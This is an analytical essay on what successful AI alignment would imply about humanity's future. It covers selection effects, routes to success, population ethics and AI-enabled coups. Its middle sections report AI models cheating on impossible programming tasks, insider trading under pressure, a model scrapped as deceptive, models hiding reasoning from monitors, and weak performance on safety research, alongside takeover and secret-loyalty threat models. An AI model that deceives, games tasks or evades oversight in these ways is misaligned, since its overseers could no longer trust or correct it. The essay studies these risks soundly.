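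Trammell illustrates the idea with two hypotheses about human psychology. Under one, violence keeps declining until humanity is permanently at peace. Under the other, some anger and impulsiveness always remain and regularly lead to wars and mass torture. If the second kind of future would be worse than no future at all, a war that ended it would prevent greater harm. Deflecting an asteroid saves both kinds of world equally, but preventing nuclear war mostly saves the violent kind. When a commenter replied that many catastrophes would be accidents, Trammell granted that the two efforts might not differ much.

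Another commenter doubted that a near-catastrophe reveals much about the long run. The person who almost started a war might be unusual, or might have behaved differently in other circumstances. Even a widespread tendency to violence could change over centuries as people learned to temper it. Trammell thought this was a good argument against putting much weight on the nuclear example, but not against the general point, since an averted catastrophe could also be evidence about technology. The objection is strongest if humanity has centuries to improve before it makes its most important choices. It is weaker if people make lasting choices about AI within a few years of nearly losing control of it, because their habits and institutions will be much the same.

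How people avert a catastrophe also affects how good we should expect the saved world to be. Suppose they reduce the risk of war by making humanity more compassionate. This saves the world only if people do become more compassionate, so Trammell expects it to save mostly good worlds. We can't expect the same of an emergency fix that leaves everyone as reckless as before.

MacAskill and Trammell also give a counterexample to their own argument. Nobody knows how much an AI could achieve with a given amount of computation if its algorithms were as good as possible. If it could achieve a great deal, AI could become dangerous more quickly, which makes takeover more likely. But each unit of computation could also produce more of whatever is valuable, so the future could be better. Preventing a takeover would then be evidence that AI can be this efficient, and expected flourishing would go up. They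 measure flourishing here against a fixed standard, the future we considered the best feasible one before learning anything. They think the argument from badly run worlds is stronger, because they are unsure how closely efficiency is tied to either danger or value, but they call the matter debatable.

In the two-state example, what we learn from success depends on which world is more dangerous. If the better world has the 38 per cent risk and the worse one the 2 per cent, learning that we averted a catastrophe raises expected flourishing to 18.1 per cent, while learning only that we survived lowers it to about 8 per cent. If both worlds have the same risk, neither discovery changes expected flourishing. The strength of the selection effect therefore depends on how closely danger is linked to bad prospects, which nobody has measured.

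Another worry is that a world saved from one catastrophe may face another. MacAskill and Trammell point out that we don't know how high the yearly risk of catastrophe is, and that most preventable catastrophes occur in worlds where it is high. Someone who has just prevented one should therefore expect more danger.

### Three routes to success

Alignment could succeed because it was easy, because people were careful and coordinated, or because they were lucky, and each explanation implies a different sort of world.

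If alignment was easy, ordinary methods worked for almost everyone who used them. Careless developers succeeded along with careful ones, so success is weak evidence that the world is well run. It is better evidence about who has obedient AI, which could be anyone able to train a powerful model. Jan Leike of Anthropic warns in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that it is also easy to push a model's behaviour in a malicious direction, and that an equally capable evil version of Claude, Anthropic's AI, would be "pretty easy" to make. If alignment is easy, the world may therefore contain many capable AIs that loyally serve bad people.

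If alignment succeeded through caution and coordination, developers took the time to test their systems and held back when the tests went badly, and their rivals did the same. Transformer reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks the risk from misaligned AI could fall to 7 per cent with enough political will and coordination, and that he describes the risk as "very elastic" to effort. People would have shown that they can restrain competition, which they may also need to do to keep any real say over the future. They might also have inspectors, treaties and habits of cooperation to use on later problems.

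But caution does not always require agreement. A company or country far ahead of everyone else could slow down on its own, or use its lead to stop the others. Success would then be evidence of concentrated power, not evidence that rivals could cooperate.

The third possibility is that people were lucky. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that the chance of avoiding an AI takeover was better than 10 per cent even if AI safety hardly grew as a field and made no surprising discoveries. Training might happen to produce AIs with human-like concepts and no grand ambitions. Crude precautions, such as using some AIs to watch others, might work well enough for systems at roughly human level, and well-behaved AIs might then outnumber the rest and help contain them. Karnofsky expected the effort to look messy up close, as he thinks most successful human projects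 do.

A world that succeeded by muddling through would have shown little ability to deal with large problems, and would face the next one with the same institutions. Even if alignment turned out to be easy, the developers who raced ahead would have been lucky if nobody could have known that beforehand.

The example below shows how the routes affect the selection. It assumes that three cases are equally likely and that each world is as likely to be well run as badly run. The chances of success are invented, but the chance of flourishing is still 19 per cent in well-run worlds and 1 per cent in badly run ones.

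| Case | Chance of success if well run | Chance of success if badly run | Share of successful worlds that are well run | Expected flourishing given success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary methods are enough | 95% | 95% | 50% | 10% |
| Success takes caution and coordination | 60% | 10% | 86% | 16.4% |
| Success is a matter of luck | 10% | 10% | 50% | 10% |

Success is good news about the world only in the middle case, where badly run worlds seldom succeed. It is also evidence about which case we are in. Of the successful worlds, 68 per cent needed only ordinary methods, 25 per cent needed caution and coordination, and 7 per cent succeeded by luck. Across all of them, expected flourishing is 11.6 per cent, only slightly above the initial 10 per cent.

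For someone who is sure that ordinary methods are not enough, 78 per cent of successful worlds relied on caution and coordination, and expected flourishing given success is 15 per cent. People who think alignment is hard thus have a reason to be more hopeful than others about what follows success, unless they think that only luck could save us.

The result also assumes that worlds that are good at safety tend to have good aims. A police state might control its AIs very well, because it inspects everything and punishes carelessness, and still create a terrible future. If enough of the worlds that succeed through caution are like this, the 16.4 per cent figure is far too high.

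A commenter on Trammell's essay argued that alignment research does the most good in the middle case, where alignment is neither too hard nor too easy. In those worlds, some people would build misaligned AIs unless this research helped them avoid it. The commenter therefore suggested combining the research with efforts to make developers more careful and to put coalitions of careful teams in the lead, which might also improve the worlds that the research saves.

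### How likely success looks now

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth gave AI about a 10 per cent chance of turning out aligned if researchers just continued with deep learning and used whatever worked. By November 2025, the AI safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso was "fairly convinced" that intent alignment was basically happening. His essay *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025) argues that more training by reward has mostly made models better at following their developers' intentions, although the classic worry was that it would give them strange goals of their own. In an experiment he discusses, by the safety organisation Apollo, an AI share trader under pressure from its managers traded on inside information. It almost never did so when its instructions strongly discouraged insider trading, so he thinks it was trying to please its managers. He also points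 out that nobody has seen models plotting to take over the world in the reasoning they write before they answer. He expects each aligned model to help align the next.

Commenters disagreed about both current and future AI. One cited Anthropic's own report on Claude Opus 4.5, which found that the model cheated on 35 per cent of impossible programming tasks even when told to say if a task was impossible. Another had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a document and got invented ones that looked like exactly what he wanted. Garriga-Alonso thought this was mainly a problem of reliability, but said it changed his mind a bit. A deeper objection was that gaining power helps with almost any goal, and that current AIs may fail to seek it only because they plan too poorly to benefit from it. Similarly, a chess program does not aim for good endgames until it can recognise them. Garriga-Alonso replied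 that models have already learned this reasoning from their training data and still do not act on it. But he conceded that the real issue might be that nobody knows what AGI will be like, so nobody can test it yet.

In *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic says current models are pretty well aligned, but he remains very concerned about future ones. One reader replied that existing systems already provide evidence about the hard part of the problem, because they show that intelligence does not always look like ruthless optimisation.

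Leike gives the most concrete evidence of progress. Anthropic has one AI put another in tempting situations, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people, while a third AI judges the result. On this imperfect measure, Anthropic's models improved markedly over six months of 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's also improved. Leike plans to build an AI that does alignment research as well as humans do, and to have it work out how to align superintelligence, which he still calls an unsolved problem. A reader objected that copies of one model would tend to make the same subtle mistakes, whereas human scientists catch errors because they work independently and make different mistakes.

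In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Boaz Barak of OpenAI found that more capable models were also better aligned, but that alignment was not improving fast enough to match the higher stakes. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly continue scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI was becoming less able to rely on reading its models' written reasoning, because they were getting better at manipulating it and could do more without writing anything down. This weakens one of Garriga-Alonso's main arguments, since a clean written record is less reassuring if a model can reason without writing it down.

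The news since then has also been mixed. In October, The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* (2026) reported that OpenAI had scrapped the model it planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. In November, Mowshowitz's *AI #194* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. That is a poor sign for plans like Leike's, which depend on AIs doing such research well.

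Leike, Hubinger, Barak and Pachocki all work for companies that sell AI, which gives them a reason to be reassuring and makes their doubts more credible. Garriga-Alonso points out that people who work on a problem have the opposite incentive, because they gain importance and job security if it looks large. There is good evidence that current methods can correct many faults in current models. Evidence about systems too capable for people to check is much weaker, and optimists and pessimists disagree mostly about those systems.

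If Pachocki is right, ordinary methods at full speed will not be enough, and success would require caution or luck. He calls for voluntary slowdowns until developers share safety standards, for auditors or governments to enforce those standards, and for international coordination. OpenAI's decision to scrap a model shows that a company will sometimes hold back when its tests go badly, but it is much weaker evidence that rival companies and governments would hold back together.

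## Would humans who can choose the future choose a good one?

Suppose that AIs stay aligned, and that some humans have enough influence, and enough protection from competition, to choose where the future goes. They might still choose a future much worse than the best one open to them, without malice and without anybody noticing. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill make the fullest case for this in two essays of 2025. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that only a narrow range of futures contains most of the value humanity could achieve. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* asks, among other things, whether people would aim for that range. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI.)

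Success can be likely even when the target is narrow. Very few ways of arranging metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. The pessimistic conclusion therefore requires both that the target is narrow and that people will not aim at it well enough.

### Errors that are easy to miss

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Most people today would probably be delighted with such a world, but it might still be seriously flawed.

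History gives some reason to doubt that they would. Since the beginning of farming, most people have lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women or punished criminals cruelly, and often not even the victims saw that these practices were wrong. People with many different moral views also see a grave flaw in the present, though not the same one. Opponents of abortion object to more than 70 million abortions a year. People who care equally about those in every country object that millions of children die of easily preventable diseases. People who care about animals object that tens of billions of them live in misery on farms.

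Wealth and technology might remove some of these flaws, but they would not correct a mistake about what to aim for. For example, people might choose the wrong population size. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, a small and very happy population might achieve only a tiny fraction of the possible value, and nobody in it would complain on behalf of people who never existed. On a critical-level view, a life makes the world better only if its wellbeing exceeds some threshold, so a huge population of happy but very short-lived beings might make the world worse.

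People could also be wrong about what makes a life go well. Theories of wellbeing mostly agree in practice today, because all of them imply that health, money and education help people. They would stop agreeing once engineers could design minds. The life of a being in permanent bliss, without friends, knowledge or autonomy, might be close to ideal if only experience matters, but close to worthless if friendship and knowledge matter in themselves.

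Space raises similar difficulties. If whoever arrives first may keep what they find, a few people could end up owning most of the resources humanity will ever have. Dividing space equally may give much of it to people who waste it or do harm with it. Leaving the stars untouched would suit some environmentalists, but it would be a huge waste to anyone who thinks a planet of flourishing lives is better than bare rock. Even a modest preference for the near future could be a large error. Someone who values each year 2 per cent less than the one before gives the first 200 years about 98 per cent of the total weight.

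Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that often no option is safe on every reasonable view, though they don't say which answers are right. They also suspect that people underestimate how hard it is to reach a great future, because each time people got what they had thought would be enough, they would see how much better things could be.

The list makes the target look somewhat smaller than it is on any one view, because it combines errors from many views. Someone who cares only about experience, for example, has no reason to worry about bliss without autonomy. But people who don't know which view is correct have to worry about every error on the list.

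### Value as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a single error could greatly reduce the value of the future, because that value is more like a product of factors than a sum. Someone with close friends, rewarding work and otherwise good health may still have a poor life because of severe chronic pain. If six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78 but their product is only 0.02.

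In Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model, the factors are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The table below compares this with the opposite extreme, in which all the factors are always equal to one another. This comparison is only an illustration and is not one they make. A future counts as mostly great here if the product of its factors is above one half.

| Number of factors | Average value, independent | Chance of a mostly-great future, independent | Average value, moving together | Chance of a mostly-great future, moving together |
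|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 15% | 33% | 29% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 3.3% | 25% | 21% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.08% | 17% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 4 in a billion | 9% | 7% |

With five independent factors, the average is one half multiplied by itself five times, or 1/32. The chance that the product exceeds one half is:

1 − ½ × (1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6 + L⁴/24), where L = ln 2 ≈ 0.693

This comes to about 0.075 per cent. If all five factors have the same score, u, the value is u⁵. It averages 1/6 and exceeds one half when u is above 0.87, which happens 13 per cent of the time.

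These figures treat a future with perfect scores as the best one. With five independent factors, the best feasible future, taken as the one at the 99.99th percentile, scores only about 0.64. Measuring futures against that score raises the average to about 5 per cent and the chance of a mostly-great future to 0.6 per cent. The figures for factors that move together hardly change.

The result therefore depends heavily on the factors being independent. If they move together instead, the average is about five times higher, and a mostly-great future is about 170 times more likely (or 20 times, by the 99.99th-percentile standard). Even a 10 per cent probability that the factors move together, with 90 per cent on independence, raises the chance of a mostly-great future to 1.4 per cent, nearly all of it from the case where they move together.

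These factors are probably partly linked, but no evidence establishes how closely. Honest AI advisers, open debate and a habit of correcting mistakes would help with every factor, and a fanatical government could make them all go badly. But success on one factor often does little for another. Over the past century, many countries extended civil rights to people they had excluded, while factory farming grew from nothing to more than 70 billion land animals a year.

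The model also assumes that nobody deliberately influences the factors. If people could reliably keep each of five independent factors between 0.8 and 1, the average value would be 59 per cent of the maximum. The product model supports the claim that only a narrow range of futures is good, but it cannot show that people will fail to reach one. It also doesn't establish how many factors there are, which matters almost as much as whether they are independent.

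### Moral views that are hard to satisfy

Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define what it means for one future to have half the value of another. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. If a future is exactly as good as a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction, its value is 0.3. Anyone who denies that common-sense utopia is mostly great must therefore hold that a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this does not seem obvious. They call a moral view "fussy" if few likely futures come close to the best one on that view, and "easygoing" if many do.

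On an unbounded view, there is no limit to how good things can be. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most plausible unbounded views are those on which achievable value grows in proportion to resources, as it roughly does on the total view. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what is possible. Even filling them all might not be enough for a mostly great future, because some uses of the same matter and energy may be far better than others. In a survey that Moorhouse and MacAskill cite, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about minds that nobody has built yet. But if the best use of resources is more than twice as good as an ordinary happy one, a universe full of ordinary happiness would fall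 short of mostly great, because it would achieve less than half of the possible value.

A bounded view sets a ceiling on value. A civilisation near the ceiling could waste a great deal and lose little, but only if the ceiling is fairly low and applies to the difference humanity makes. If it applies to the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of other civilisations, humanity's contribution is a tiny part of the total. Over such a small range, the curve relating total value to what humans do is almost straight, so value still grows nearly in proportion to what they do.

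Much then depends on how one counts goods and bads. One can subtract the bads from the goods and apply the ceiling to the balance, or apply a ceiling to each separately and then subtract. The example below uses the curve x/(x + 1), chosen for simplicity, on which one happy star system gets halfway to the ceiling. About 10²² stars are within reach.

| Future | Goods and bads counted apart | Goods and bads counted together |
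|---|---|---|
| One happy star system and nothing else | 50% | 50% |
| 10²² happy systems and one miserable one | just under 50% | almost 100% |
| Three quarters happy, one quarter miserable | 0% | almost 100% |
| Equal numbers of each, plus one more happy system | 0% | 50% |

If good and bad systems are counted separately, a single miserable system among 10²² happy ones would stop the future from being mostly great. That is the same proportion as spending about four millionths of a cent of the world's $400 trillion of wealth on bad things. If they are counted together, a quarter of all systems could be miserable without much loss. But then one extra happy system can turn a worthless universe into a mostly-great one, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find implausible. They conclude that only a small and unattractive group of views is easygoing.

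They reach this conclusion by judging which views are plausible, and other people may judge differently. They also consider only views that can compare every pair of futures, so their argument doesn't cover the view that a universe of bliss and a universe of wisdom are incomparable.

Uncertainty about which view is right makes common-sense utopia harder to assess. Suppose it is worth 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded ones. Someone who finds all three equally likely might average them, get 0.53, and conclude that common-sense utopia is mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this assumes each view has the same amount at stake between extinction and the best feasible future. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. By the averaging method, that discovery should have cut the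 unbounded view's influence to less than a billionth of what it was, which seems absurd. The methods Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer give the unbounded view more weight, which makes common-sense utopia look worse. But they call such comparisons "very thorny" and draw no strong conclusion from them.

### The value of variety

On the total view, the best future with fixed resources would consist of endless copies of whichever mind produces the most wellbeing from them. Many people find this ideal bleak. *The Saturation View* (2026), a Forethought draft by MacAskill that came out of work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, offers an alternative on which variety is valuable in itself.

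One way to value a future is to place every possible kind of experience on a map. A good experience adds value at its own place and at those nearby, and a better one adds more, but the more value a place already has, the less further experiences add there. The world's value is the total across the map, minus a similar total for bad experiences. In a toy version with nine regions, unlimited copies of one life can never bring the total above 6, but a variety of lives can bring it close to 9. MacAskill thinks a realistic map would need at least trillions of trillions of regions, so copies of one life would add value to almost none of it.

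This view puts a ceiling on value, so it does not imply that a minute chance of something astronomically good outweighs a certainty of something wonderful. But the future is still hard to get right on this view. MacAskill, in his replies to comments on *The Saturation View*, points out that even a future of joyful and highly diverse lives could miss most of the value if all of them were human in character and none resembled an AI or an alien. Individual choice might not help, because if everyone picks the best life for themselves, they may all pick much the same life and produce a more uniform world than any of them wanted.

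Elliott Thornley objected that replacing copies of the best life with varied lives makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill replied that variety makes the whole collection of lives better, much as a person might prefer a life of many wonderful experiences to one perfect moment on repeat. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* makes a broader criticism. It argues that variety matters because people find out what is worth wanting by living in different ways. On this account, no theorist can work out the best future in advance, and a map that MacAskill adjusts to fit his intuitions will only reproduce them.

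That is a good reason not to build a future from anyone's formula, and MacAskill himself says that committing to a particular vision now would be a great mistake. But it is a weaker reply to the worry that humans will choose badly, because if people can learn what is valuable only through long experiment, those who make large choices early are likely to get them wrong.

### Would an ordinary good future be a failure?

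Many people would deny that a peaceful, free and happy world is a failure just because a grander one was possible. Moorhouse accepts part of this in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. He says that measuring futures as fractions of the best one leaves a "missing mood", because a future with a tiny fraction of the possible value sounds barren. Yet its joy and discovery would be real, and could exceed everything good that has happened so far. A world with a flourishing of 5 per cent could therefore be one that nearly everyone alive today would love to live in.

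Someone who refuses to trade common-sense utopia for a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction could have either of two reasons. They might think the best feasible future is less than twice as good as common-sense utopia, which would count directly against the narrow target. Or they might think it is far better, but that nobody has the right to gamble with everyone's lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill can accept this second reason because they are ranking outcomes, not saying what people may do to reach them. Most people have probably never separated the two reasons, so their reluctance to gamble is not clear evidence for an easygoing view.

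A commenter in the thread agreed that the target is narrow but doubted that people should aim for it. The commenter argued that if people will probably miss it, they might do better to keep improving the society they have and settle in a very good region that is easier to reach. This is sensible advice unless people who settle there can no longer reach anything better.

### Futures worse than nothing

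The product model cannot represent a future worse than no future, because none of its factors falls below zero. Moorhouse says he and MacAskill left such futures out to keep the argument focused, and that they do not consider them negligible. They think the suffering of farmed animals may already outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing of the last few centuries.

Even rare bad futures can greatly lower the average. If nine in ten surviving futures have 10 per cent of the best feasible value and the tenth has minus 90 per cent, the average is zero. The result also depends on how heavily suffering weighs against happiness. MacAskill estimates that, given moral uncertainty, bads should count for about 4 to 10 times as much as goods. If the same resources can produce either happiness or suffering of equal intensity, the future is worse than nothing once more than a fifth of those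 resources go into suffering at a weight of 4, or more than one eleventh at a weight of 10.

Some people reject this kind of weighing altogether. Simon Knutsson, who writes on population ethics, considers it immoral to make happy people happier at the expense of somebody else's suffering. On a view like that, it could be wrong to create even a vast and mostly blissful civilisation. MacAskill suspects that increasing the good in the future is usually a higher priority than preventing astronomical suffering, though he says he is far from certain. His reasons are that he expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones, and that suffering on that scale is hard to prevent.

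The Saturation View has particular trouble with very bad worlds, and MacAskill calls its treatment of them the strongest argument against his view. If bad experiences, like good ones, add less and less to the total, then adding any amount of similar suffering to a world already full of torment would make it better, as long as one slightly good life of a new kind was added too. If instead the badness of suffering has no limit, a tiny chance of a large enough hell outweighs a near-certain paradise. A commenter on a forum summary of *The Saturation View* added that lives could be enormously complex mixtures of ecstasy and agony, each unique and barely worth living. Since no two would be alike, their value would keep adding up, and enough of them might outweigh any amount of suffering.

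### Would reflection bring people to agree?

Few people are sadists, and most would probably want others to flourish if they had time to think about it. If AI gave them all the time and advice they needed, they might come to agree on what is good and then bring it about. Moorhouse and MacAskill found that a surprising number of people who read drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* believed something like this, even about a global dictator. For people to bring about a good future this way, most of those with power would have to reach the right view, or one close to it, and care enough to act on it.

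Much of what people already agree is important, such as health and prosperity, is useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on it while wanting very different things in the end. Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, after its president reported a revelation at a time of intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Hardly anyone has reflected for long on what they ultimately want, and small differences between people's views could become large ones if they did.

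Past moral progress is encouraging, but it may not continue. Liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies, in which case they could fade once human labour has no economic value. Many advances also happened because the victims of an injustice campaigned against it. Chickens and people who will never exist cannot do that, and digital minds may not do it if their designers make them enjoy their servitude.

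AI advisers could do much more than any human philosopher to correct people's factual mistakes, point out their contradictions and simulate what they would conclude after millions of years of thought. This should remove many disagreements, since people often differ over a policy only because they expect different consequences from it. But people may not want this help. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, and people might likewise ask an AI how to promote their religion or their country without ever asking whether they should. They might also ignore the conclusions they would reach after more reflection. A man buying his partner a birthday present may suspect that, after enough ethical reflection, he would no longer see why his partner should come before a stranger, but he will probably buy the present anyway.

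Moorhouse and MacAskill mainly argue that agreement is unlikely whether or not moral realism is true. If there are moral truths, they may be strange and demanding. People might accept them and not care, or avoid learning them in case they started to care. If there are no moral truths, there is no single view that reflection would lead everyone to. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which of an enormous range of possible experiences is best, and shared human preferences do little to settle that.

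The argument gives better reasons to doubt that moral truths exist than to accept its claim about how people would respond to them. Nobody knows how strange the truth would be, and a patient adviser might make it attractive. If there are no moral truths, the argument relies heavily on only a narrow range of futures counting as good. Someone with a less demanding moral view does not need others to choose exactly the right experience, because rough agreement on happiness, freedom and the absence of cruelty would be enough. The argument therefore supports expecting widespread failure only to the extent that demanding moral views are justified.

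Very rich people might give most of their wealth away, because they need only so much for themselves and can always find more ways to help others, but present evidence gives this little support. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return. People with superintelligence might be far richer than today's billionaires, but selfish wants can also grow without limit. Somebody might collect galaxies, for example, or want more of them than a rival has. Generous people can also use their wealth to advance a bad idea.

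Some obstacles would remain even if reflection worked well. False beliefs might spread more easily than true ones, competition might deprive people of the choice, or people might make binding decisions before they had finished thinking. If only some people reach the right view, they may still get much of what they want by trading with the rest.

These arguments have changed MacAskill's own estimate of the chance of flourishing. In an earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*, he put it at less than 1 per cent. He raised it to nearly 10 per cent after considering the possibility of agreement and trade, then lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent after closer study. These figures are his judgements and aren't calculated in the essays.

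### A choice people already face

How people treat AI systems is an early test of whether they can choose well. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. The ban took effect on 12 November, the date on ConductAtlas's archived copy of the company's usage policy. Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026) that the ban applies only in extreme cases and does not cover ordinary frustration, dark creative themes or research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status.

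Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he had called protecting their welfare "very dangerous". If models learn in training that their welfare matters, he expects them to be very hard to control.

People could make a grave mistake by giving AIs too few rights or too many. If AIs have interests that matter, cruelty by users may be the smallest part of the problem. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that deleting a digital being or heavily altering it might amount to killing it, and that owning one might be wrong even if it enjoyed its work. Anthropic's rule restrains a small number of abusive users but doesn't address ownership or deletion. On the other hand, giving AIs the vote, and with it most of the power, would be a disaster if something about human values is especially important.

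Suleyman's worry about control does not depend on his belief that AIs feel nothing, because a conscious AI could be just as hard to control. If he is right about the effects of training but wrong about consciousness, people would have a reason to keep a conscious being ignorant of its own interests for their own safety, and they would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

People could settle part of this dispute by reflecting with good advice. Researchers could train some models to believe that their welfare matters, train others without that belief, and compare how well the two groups obey. Consciousness is harder to test, because a developer can train a model to report either misery or contentment. AI advisers might likewise tell people that digital minds are mere tools because their developers trained them to. Strong protections for digital minds would cost Anthropic and Microsoft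 money, since both sell AI.

People who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about how to judge them. Suppose a company runs a million identical copies of a contented model. The millionth copy adds as much value as the first on the total view, but it might add less on the Saturation View, though MacAskill expects the difference to be slight until there are far more copies. Someone who thinks owning such a being is wrong would say the company has committed the same wrong a million times.

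## What happens if a few people control the aligned AI?

People with good intentions and good advice may still choose badly. When many people share power, others can object to a bad choice and sometimes reverse it. That becomes much harder if a few people use obedient AI to take over, and those people may not have good intentions.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, and AI that replaced these people would remove their power to refuse. That power can stop a coup. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but they gave up within three days, after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Supporters also expect rewards, so even a brutal ruler has to share some wealth and influence with them, but a ruler served by loyal AIs would not have to.

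The strength of this check depends on how independently people decide. Suppose, for illustration, that a coup needs ten commanders, and that each has an 80 per cent chance of obeying, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8 to the power of 10, or 11 per cent. If ten copies of one AI model replace the commanders, they will probably all respond alike, so the chance stays close to 80 per cent. Real commanders do influence one another, because nobody wants to end up on the losing side, but they would still disagree more often than identical copies. Using copies could also protect the public, because if the model reliably refuses to join a coup, every copy will refuse.

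### Routes to a human takeover

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes three conditions that would make a takeover easier. AIs might be openly loyal to the head of an organisation, such as a president or chief executive, and obey that person even when doing so breaks the law. They might seem to serve the public while secretly working for whoever tampered with them. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, persuasion or weapons design. Heads of state, military leaders and the heads of AI companies are best placed to exploit these conditions.

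*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes how such a takeover might unfold. They find a military coup easiest to imagine. Once AI-controlled forces are stronger than the human army, whoever commands those forces has the final say. A leader could also win by political means, with far better advice than any rival could get, and then keep holding elections that no longer decided anything. Or a chief executive with open authority over the AIs could gain secret control by ordering them to make the next generation loyal to the chief executive alone, which would probably not even be illegal. The new ruler could then replace even the supporters who had helped, which is one reason such a regime might last.

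To prevent this, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to agree early on rules that require AIs to refuse to help with coups, and require those working for governments and armies to follow the law rather than the wishes of one official. They also want experts to check models for secret loyalties, and developers to secure models well enough that even insiders cannot tamper with them unnoticed. Several independent bodies should have access to the most capable systems, so that no faction has sole access. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that in a constitutional crisis where it is unclear who is in the right, military AIs could stay out of it and leave the matter to human soldiers. This works only while there are enough human soldiers to settle it.

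Kokotajlo and colleagues expect many powerful people to support measures to prevent AI-enabled coups, if only because they fear somebody else's coup, and others to resist them. Nobody has yet used AI to seize a country, so the case for the danger rests on reasoning about how such a coup would work.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that a human coup could also help a misaligned AI seize power. The plotters would have to trust the AI and could not easily have other people oversee it, so some attempted human takeovers would end as AI takeovers. Assuming that alignment succeeds removes those cases and leaves the ones in which the AI hands power to the plotters as they intended.

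### Misalignment or misuse

Making AI obedient may make the people who control it more dangerous, even though it makes the AI itself less so. The forum essay *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* argues that any method for pointing an AGI at universal flourishing can also point it at anything else, so some person or group will end up choosing its goal.

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) think a misaligned AGI might well take over. But a would-be dictator needs an AI that is at least partly aligned, because nobody can carry out a long and complicated plan with an AI that does not reliably follow it.

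Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung define alignment as a match between an AI's goals and those of some group. If the AI gives no weight to anyone outside the group, members can use it against outsiders. If the group includes every being whose interests count, there are no outsiders, so alignment does not have to create this danger. In practice, the danger depends on the kind of alignment and on who can change it. They expect several features of an AGI to affect the risks of misalignment and misuse differently.

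| Feature of the AGI | Risk that it takes over | Risk that people misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Its goals follow its controllers' goals as these change ("dynamic" alignment) | Lower | Higher |
| Its goals match only what its controllers want now ("static" alignment) | Higher | Lower |
| It lets people correct it | Lower | Higher |
| It does little on its own initiative | Lower | Higher |
| Unusual or hostile inputs do not change its behaviour | Little direct effect, but higher if its goals are bad | Lower |

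If an AI lets people correct its goals, the wrong people can change them too. An AI that does little on its own initiative is less likely to seize power, but it also won't resist someone who tries to misuse it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are most hopeful about research on stable behaviour, because it does not directly give anyone finer control over an AI's goals. They also see promise in AIs with limited goals, such as having fun tonight, because extreme power does little to help achieve them.

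Current alignment methods do not reliably prevent misuse. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but users keep finding ways around the harmlessness training, and a small amount of further training can remove its effects. The same methods can instil bad goals as readily as good ones. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged in 2022 that one of their methods could make it "easier to train pernicious systems". Developers have the most freedom to retrain a model, but anyone who steals or downloads its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, gains much the same freedom. An AI aligned with everyone's interests could therefore end up serving whoever controls its weights.

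Even so, more alignment can reduce the total danger while increasing the risk of misuse. Suppose a misaligned AGI has a 60 per cent chance of leading to a takeover, and an aligned one has a 20 per cent chance of leading to catastrophic misuse.

| Chance that AGI is aligned | Risk of AI takeover | Risk of catastrophic misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| 80% | 12% | 16% | 28% |

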